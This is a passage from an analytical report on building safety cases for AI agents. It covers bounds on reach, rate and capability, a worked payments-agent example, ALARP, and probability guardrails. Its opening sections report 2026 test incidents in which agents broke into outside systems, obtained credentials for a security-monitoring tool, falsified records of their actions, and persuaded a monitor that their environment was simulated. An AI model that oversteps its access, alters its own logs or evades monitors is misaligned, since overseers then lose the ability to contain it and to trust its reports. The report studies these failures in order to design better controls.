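The Anthropic incidents are the best argument for assuming that a procedure will be breached. An analyst who wrote "the network is connected by mistake" would have had to ask what the model could reach, which was any system on the public internet. Anthropic could then have added a second barrier or a monitor that stopped unexpected connections. When Anthropic replays the incidents, its newer live monitors reliably catch the behaviour.

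The prompt was a poor second safeguard because it depended on the same mistaken belief as the network. With the connection open, the prompt's statement that there was no internet was false, and it gave the model a reason to treat real companies as fictional. Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions, which remain valid even if the network is open.

A monitor can fail for the same reason that the model it watches misbehaves. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning after a run and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it also accepted the model's argument that its environment was simulated.

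In OpenAI's case, a single shared internal service undermined both the separation between agents and their isolation from the internet, so an analyst would have been wrong to count these as two independent barriers. On 19 July, agents in another test gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. There is no evidence that they used these to disable the monitoring, but containment and detection were no longer clearly independent.

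The records were not entirely reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The falsifications it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The equivalent at the purchasing company would be an agent that could both spend money and alter the log its supervisors used to check the spending.

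OpenAI concluded that it needs overlapping, independent controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack. It says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But a more ordinary alert had reached responders two weeks before the breach, and they let the run continue. Earlier detection therefore helps only if the safety case also allows for responders making the wrong decision after an alert.

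### How far the evidence goes

These few incidents come from two companies, which both chose what to search for and when to publish. The known total also depends on how thoroughly the companies search. Anthropic found its fourth incident while collecting records for METR, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review. The incidents show that these failures are credible, but they are not enough to estimate a reliable rate for the industry.

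METR's report provides some independent evidence, but it has its own limits. OpenAI set the dates METR could investigate and could redact non-public information, though METR said that any redaction important to its conclusions was explained. METR's staff had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught errors in the agents' work and expected that others remained.

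Australia plans to rely less on voluntary reporting. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the government accepted all the recommendations of its review, including immediate reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and intends to put them into law next year.

The companies had also removed some safeguards for the tests, so the results may exaggerate how often released products would behave this way. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's normal instructions and software for its coding agent reduced attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of their previous rate. Anthropic says the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. Casar objected that outsiders could not check such claims while the company withheld its logs. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript,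 but not the others.

Even so, if a test requires staff to switch off safeguards, its safety case has to show that the remaining controls alone are sufficient for a less restricted model.

The known harm was modest compared with large human-led breaches. Hackers who attacked the Australian insurer Medibank in 2022 obtained data on about 9.7 million current and former customers, whereas the government later published the Medicare information that OpenAI's agent had accessed. But the Medicare breach exposed no patient records because the portal did not contain any, not because of OpenAI's procedures or the agent's restraint.

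## How can a case bound AI failure, and what if it cannot?

A safety case can deliberately rely on limits like the one in the Medicare breach, where the portal had no patient records to expose. It would then show that the harm would be tolerable whatever the AI did. Nuclear specialists favour this approach for AI in their plants.

### Treating the AI as a part that may fail

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) write that no method exists for calculating the probability that an AI component will fail, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. They therefore advise, but do not require, operators to make sure that an AI failure is tolerable or that more robust systems can deal with it. If conventional software restricts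 the AI's outputs to a range that is always safe, the operator does not need to predict how the AI will fail.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a research report that the safety consultancy wrote for ONR, takes a similar view. Adelard thinks an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software, so operators will mainly have to justify the system around it. They can claim that the AI's failure would cause no hazard, that other equipment or people would prevent the hazard, or that the AI removes a greater risk than it creates. The regulators illustrate the last claim with a robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed cabinet. The robot might damage the cabinet, but this risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose it spares the workers.

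To claim that a failure causes no hazard, the analyst must know every output the AI could produce. This is practical for an AI that adjusts one valve, because the analyst can check each position the valve can physically reach. Adelard points out that a random number generator connected to the valve would pass the same check. The safety argument therefore does not depend on the AI working well, and the operator must show separately that the AI is worth having.

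*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) illustrates the approach with a car. AI can run the adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, while radar and simple rules prevent collisions. If a conventional controller has to take over from the AI, the designer must show that a monitor will hand over control before the system becomes unsafe. The conventional controller must then be able to keep the system safe, and neither the AI nor the monitor may be able to make that controller fail.

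Winther and Fredriksen argue that the AI's mistakes then become mainly a problem of reliability. But a backup can fail too, and a poor AI will need it more often. Suppose emergency brakes fail once in every 10,000 uses. If the car needs them once a year, they will fail about once in 10,000 years, but if the AI's driving requires them 50 times a year, they will fail about once in 200 years. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe a similar problem at a power plant, where an AI system recommends less maintenance on the turbine. The turbine then shuts down more often, which shuts down the reactor and puts extra demand on its safety systems. Winther and Fredriksen propose adding a monitor that returns control to the old system when the AI performs badly.

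This approach is harder to apply to an agent that can write and run its own code. Bye (2026) suggests in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that an operator can base its safety claim on traditional systems if the AI has limited inputs and outputs. But he asks what criteria would show that a system is confined, and whether hidden links could defeat that confinement. Adelard doubts that anyone could list every action open to a fully autonomous AI. It expects such systems to be acceptable only where they have no safety significance or where something outside the AI limits what they can do, such as the walls around a robot.

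### Four kinds of bound

A safety case can bound AI failure with limits on what an agent can reach or on how much it can do before somebody stops it. If neither limit is strong enough, the case has to depend on the model's lack of skill or on an estimate that harm is unlikely.

| Kind of bound | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | A complete list of the agent's access, and tests of each enforced limit | Someone sets a limit wrongly, or the agent finds a password that extends its access |
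| Time and volume before detection | An enforced maximum rate, and measured delays in noticing and stopping a failure | Nobody notices, or the harm is complete within seconds |
| Capability ceiling with a margin | Tests by people trying hard to get the model's best performance | New tools raise the model's ability, or the test measures the wrong skill |
| Estimated probability | A model of how harm could happen, with data to support each step | The model leaves out a route to harm, or its figures are guesses |

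The bounds on reach and time depend mostly on the equipment and people around the AI, while the other two depend on what the model can do or is likely to do.

### A payments agent with a $2 million account

In an invented example separate from the purchasing company, a firm lets an AI agent make ten payments a day of up to $1,000 each. The nominal loss is $10,000 a day, the amount lost if every permitted payment is wrong. If the agent repeats a day's batch by mistake, the loss is $20,000. The agent's reach is the $2 million in the account.

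The firm asks its bank to cap total payments at $50,000 a day. Staff check the account every three days and stop the agent if something is wrong, so the firm now calculates a worst loss of $150,000. If it runs ten copies of the agent, each with its own account and the same cap and checks, one shared flaw could cost it $1.5 million.

| What the firm assumes | Largest loss | What the figure depends on |
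|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps to its limit | $10,000 a day | The agent following its instructions |
| The agent repeats one batch | $20,000 that day | Nothing causing a third batch |
| No limit works | $2 million | The bank giving no credit and nobody adding money |
| The cap works and staff check every three days | $150,000 | The bank enforcing the cap and staff checking on time |
| Ten copies share one flaw | $1.5 million | The same arrangements working for all ten accounts |

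The firm still has to decide which of these losses it could bear. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a technique called risk bearing capacity, which specifies how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. If the firm could survive a loss of $400,000, it could accept one agent but not ten. This test covers only the firm's own survival, so harm to others, such as a supplier that goes bankrupt because the agent paid someone else, would need a separate assessment.

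The ten agents together need $100,000 a day for normal work, so the bank could cap their combined spending at that amount. This would cut the worst loss over three days from $1.5 million to $300,000. Each agent could still spend up to $50,000 on a busy day if the others spent less. The cap works even if all ten agents fail together, but a fault in the bank's software could now remove the limit on every account.

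### How long can a failure last?

The $150,000 figure depends on an engineered control, the bank's cap, and a procedural control, the staff check. If staff miss one check, the agent could spend $300,000 in six days. If nobody ever checks, it could empty the account in 40 days.

The figure also depends on when the cap resets. Suppose the cap resets at midnight and staff check the account at noon. Between a check on Monday and the next on Thursday, the agent could spend $50,000 on each of four dates, or $200,000. The firm could avoid this by asking the bank to apply the cap to any 24-hour period.

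It would be better for the bank to block the account after $150,000 of payments until a member of staff renews its permission. A missed check would then stop the agent instead of giving it more time. Someone could still renew the permission without looking, so the firm would have to assume this happens at least once and allow for a loss of $300,000.

For harm that builds up at a steady rate, the general calculation is:

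Largest harm = maximum rate × (time to notice + time to stop)

The time it takes to notice a failure is usually the hardest part to justify. A firm might test its staff with an obvious overpayment and find that they notice it within an hour, but a payment to a supplier with a plausible name could go unnoticed for months. The analyst should use the delay for the failure that is hardest to see, and allow for nights, holidays and the chance that someone dismisses the alert.

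Winther and Fredriksen note that many physical systems change slowly enough for a monitor to watch the AI's effect before intervening. Computer systems often change too quickly for that. OpenAI's Control Room can end a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, which would be quick enough for the payments agent. But an agent copying customer records at 100 megabytes a second could take 3.5 gigabytes in that time, or 3.5 million records if each were one kilobyte.

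### Harms that do not add up like money

The firm can multiply $50,000 by three days and ten agents because each lost dollar counts the same. Other harms do not add up so simply. If ten agents leak the same password, the harm may be no greater than if one does. But two leaks can also do more harm together than separately. For example, a list of customer numbers with medical appointments may reveal little until another agent publishes the matching names.

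A stolen password can also change the calculation for money. If the payments agent finds the login of an administrator who can raise the bank's cap, the $150,000 bound no longer holds, even if the agent has spent nothing. If the same login opens a payroll account containing $30 million, the agent can reach $32 million. The analyst therefore has to follow each credential to the systems it opens, look for more credentials there, and repeat this until there are none left to follow.

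Stopping the agent may not stop the harm either. A bank can sometimes recover a payment, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a leaked customer list. For data leaks, the firm needs to limit which records the agent can read. It also needs to identify a separate worst credible failure for each type of harm.

### How far below the danger level is a model?

If an agent needs wide access, the developer may argue instead that the model is not skilled enough to do serious harm with that access. The developer chooses a capability threshold and then shows that the model is below it by a margin.

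*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how a developer could choose the level. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, then traces the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, and finally works out how capable the model would have to be to exceed the acceptable risk. Suppose a developer will accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a certain attack and expects one serious attempt every ten years. The model can then raise an attempt's chance of success by at most 1 in 1,000, since 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000.

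Each step adds uncertainty. If people attempt the attack every year instead of every ten years, the same model creates ten times the accepted risk. The permitted increase is also too small to measure in practice. If 1% of attempts succeed without the model, a trial would need about 80,000 people in each group to distinguish a rise to 1.1% from chance. So the developer would have to use a simpler test, such as whether the model can explain a particular laboratory step, and rely on experts to interpret the result.

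The size of the margin is hard to interpret for the same reason. A vessel at 90% of the minimum critical mass needs a known amount of extra uranium to become dangerous, but nobody knows how much more harm ten points on a cyber test represents. Those points might reflect several minor skills, or one skill that completes an attack. A developer can make the margin more meaningful by testing the model with better tools and more effort than it expects attackers to use, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss, but the bound can still stop holding over time.

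Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is easier to measure than the model's skill. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk. But Koessler and colleagues consider compute a poor guide to danger, so they would use it only to decide which models need closer examination.

### Can anyone estimate the probability of harm?

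Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A risk threshold addresses harm directly, whereas a capability threshold uses an AI system's capabilities as a proxy for harm. Setting the limit before estimating the risk also makes it harder for a company to argue afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

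Industries set these limits at different levels. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. An AI developer borrowing a threshold from another industry could therefore still choose from a wide range.

They object to relying on risk thresholds mainly because estimates for AI are still unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and knowledge is divided between companies, which understand the models, and governments, which know more about possible attackers. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. One remedy is to ask a different assessor about each stage of an attack, so that none of them controls the final result. But errors in the stages can multiply. If five assessors each give a probability that is half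 the true value, their combined estimate will be 32 times too low.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but do not settle them. For now, they suggest companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which risk thresholds can help set. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that many developers also look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to some baseline. Developers choose different baselines, so their results are hard to compare. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies include their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each could justify reckless behaviour by assuming that the others will be reckless.

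In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed bounding the probability of harm from an AI system's actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how a system called Scientist AI could do this as a guardrail for another AI. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action leads to harm and reject the action if that probability exceeded a limit. Where a safety rule has several possible meanings, the guardrail could favour the safest. For example, if "do not harm suppliers" might forbid paying them late, the guardrail could reject a plan to delay payment.

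The method does not work well for very unusual scenarios. The guardrail calculates the probability of harm in a scenario by dividing the probability that both the scenario and the harm occur by the probability of the scenario. If the scenario's probability is effectively zero, the result is undefined. The guardrail can exclude such scenarios, but they may be exactly the ones for which a safety case needs an answer.

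*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the guardrail further. People specify which outcome counts as harm, and the guardrail withholds a prediction if making it, rather than abstaining, would raise the natural logarithm of the odds of that harm by α or more. The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. Designers set the threshold α cautiously to allow for errors.

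Because this rule measures relative changes, it can block a tiny increase in risk and allow a much larger one. Suppose α is 2. A prediction that raises the probability of harm from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million increases the log-odds of harm by about 2.3, so the guardrail withholds it. One that raises the probability from 10% to 40% increases the log-odds by only about 1.8, so the guardrail allows it. With a stricter α of 0.5, the guardrail would block both, but would still allow a rise from 10% to 15%. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring increases in risk in absolute terms, which would avoid this problem. A safety case that used the guardrail could also add an absolute limit.

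Refusing to act can also be dangerous, for example if the AI is controlling a moving vehicle. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that such settings need their own analysis and a conservative default action.

A related proposal, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), has an agent hand control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty suggests that pursuing its goal would be risky. The paper proves that the agent's own policy will not cause any given event with a simple description before a mentor has caused it. This guarantee depends on the mentor's behavior, so if a human mentor once emptied the payments account by mistake, the proof would no longer rule out the agent doing the same.

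These results are still far from evidence that a developer could put in a safety case. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* does not provide a version that computers could run, which it leaves to future work, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* presents the full Scientist AI as a long-term aim. Adelard also warns that the confidence values AI systems produce are at best approximations, which analysts should not treat as probabilities or use to calculate reliability. The Scientist AI is meant to estimate how likely statements are to be true rather than which words are likely to come next, but its developers would have to show that its probabilities are accurate for rare and serious harms.

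### What to do when no bound holds

A developer that cannot defend its claim about the worst credible failure can first try to replace procedures with engineered limits. The payments firm did this when it asked the bank to block the account until staff renewed its permission. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, because analysts can understand more of the ways it might fail. Engineered limits still depend on people to set them up, as Anthropic's open test networks showed, so the developer needs to have each limit tested after every change, preferably by someone other than the person who configured it.

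Another option is to narrow what the AI system is used for. The three regulators sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. They distinguish systems whose output people can check before using it from those where people may not have enough time. Engineers have time to examine a maintenance plan that an AI system suggests, but they may not have time to check the output of one that controls a reactor's protection system. The payments firm could let its agent prepare payments but not send them. This reduces what the agent can do alone, but the firm then depends on staff to read the payments they approve.

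Conventional software can sometimes check the AI's output instead. Adelard gives the example of an AI that proposes designs for engineers. The AI could fail most of the time and still be useful if conventional software can reliably identify the safe designs. This works when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. The approach would not help much with an agent investigating an unfamiliar computer network, because no simple program could check all its actions in advance.

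The developer should also plan for accidents beyond the design basis. Bye expects that some design assumptions will always turn out to be wrong. He thinks that whether a fully autonomous nuclear plant is acceptable would depend partly on its worst-case consequences and its location, so a plant in a remote place, or even on the moon, might be acceptable even if an ordinary one would not be. An AI developer can apply the same idea by running risky tests on a separate network that holds no real customer data.

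For the payments firm, such a plan would address the loss of the whole $2 million. The firm could arrange insurance, keep enough money elsewhere to pay wages, and practise cancelling the agent's credentials. Staff would need a way to contact the bank at night. But Bye asks whether people who have spent years only monitoring a system will still have the skill to intervene, so the firm should test the plan with the staff who would use it. A plan can reduce the harm, but it does not justify accepting a failure that would be intolerable even if everyone carried out the plan perfectly.

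If none of these measures is enough, the remaining choice is to withhold approval. The three regulators accept that the consequences of failure may sometimes be so serious that an AI system would be "very challenging to justify". A refusal can be temporary, like OpenAI's training pauses, and the developer can return with new evidence or a narrower use. Koessler and colleagues suggest intermediate steps for when a risk threshold is crossed, such as having outside evaluators run more tests or requiring a regulator's permission. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the thresholds because the public bears much of the risk.

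Withholding approval also has drawbacks. If a regulator refuses the robot for radioactive material, workers will continue to receive the radiation dose it would have spared them. This is a good reason to compare the robot with the existing method, but such a comparison does not help a developer whose system's worst credible failure is far worse than anything the existing method could cause.

### "Reasonably practicable" when severity has no ceiling

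British safety law requires many risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues explain that many industries combine this rule with an upper threshold, above which a risk is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it. In Britain's nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

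Feakins and colleagues write that the severity of an existential catastrophe "would appear to be infinite". Multiplying it by even a negligible probability that an AI model causes one gives an infinite risk. They think the ALARP principle eases this problem, because the person responsible for the risk could decide that further reduction would be grossly disproportionate and deploy the system.

But the test for gross disproportion itself needs a figure for severity. Suppose a safety measure cuts the yearly probability of a catastrophe by one in a billion, and the operator treats a cost as grossly disproportionate if it exceeds ten times the expected benefit. The expected benefit is that reduction multiplied by the severity of the catastrophe.

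| Severity of the catastrophe | Expected yearly benefit of the measure | Most the operator must spend per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 | $10 |
| $1 trillion | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| $1,000 trillion | $1 million | $10 million |
| No ceiling | No ceiling | No limit |

In the last row, no cost could be disproportionate, so ALARP would require the operator to pay for every measure that reduced the probability at all. The operator could also be unable to compare deploying the system with leaving it switched off, because if each had even a tiny chance of infinite harm, both would have infinite risk.

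The operator could put a finite value on the catastrophe, but people would disagree about the value, and the required spending rises in proportion to it. It could instead consider only the probability of the catastrophe and require it to be below a fixed threshold. This also avoids infinite sums but needs the kind of estimate that Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable. If the operator can enforce a limit on the system's reach, the severity is bounded again, and the operator can compare costs and benefits as usual.

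*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that ALARP may be both too strict and too lax for new technology. It can require improvements to a system that is already acceptably safe. It can also be met while the risk remains unacceptable to the people affected, if no practicable measure would reduce it enough. The upper threshold rules this out in principle, but only if the operator can show which side of it the system is on, and taking every practicable measure does not show that the remaining risk is tolerable.

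Removing "reasonably" would not help. The European Commission's draft of the AI Act required developers to reduce risks from high-risk systems "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argues that this requirement would not have applied literally, because in practice a vaguely defined "state of the art" would determine how much risk society had to bear. The paper suggests ALARP as a compromise, since courts and regulators already have experience with what is reasonable. According to Koessler and colleagues, the later text of the Act requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", so someone must still make that judgement.

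### Would an unlimited worst case forbid everything?

On the other hand, a safety case that puts no limit on the failures it assumes could never justify approving anything, since even an email agent might conceivably send a message that starts a war. Koessler and colleagues complain that developers who set capability thresholds mostly ask whether a model could cause large-scale harm and pay too little attention to how likely that harm is. This can make the thresholds too restrictive, because attackers may not have access to the model and society may strengthen its defences. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) describes a wider trade-off in which too much pessimism blocks useful technology and too much optimism makes catastrophic failures more likely.

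In nuclear practice, excessive caution can create hazards, and Adelard sees a similar problem in AI. Tighter limits make a system easier to monitor but remove some of the reasons for using it. If the payments firm reduced its bank cap to $10,000 a day, it would lose at most $30,000 in three days, but the agent could not catch up after a missed day by paying 20 suppliers the next.

The objection is strongest against a rule that counts every conceivable harm. A worst credible failure excludes harms with no plausible mechanism, such as the payments agent starting a war. But the payments agent has an obvious way to empty its account, and the incidents of 2026 showed how a coding agent with network access could break into other organisations' systems.

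One could also object that firms give finance managers access to $2 million without assuming they will take it all. But firms know a good deal about what tempts people to steal, managers can lose their jobs or go to prison, and ten managers don't all have the same hidden flaw. Even so, many firms insure against theft by staff and require two signatures on large payments.

An assumption of the worst credible failure would therefore affect some uses much more than others. The payments firm could approve its agent with a $150,000 limit, as long as the agent could not reach customer data or the credentials that control the limit. If the firm gave the same model administrator access to all its systems, it would need a new safety case and might not find a bound it could defend.
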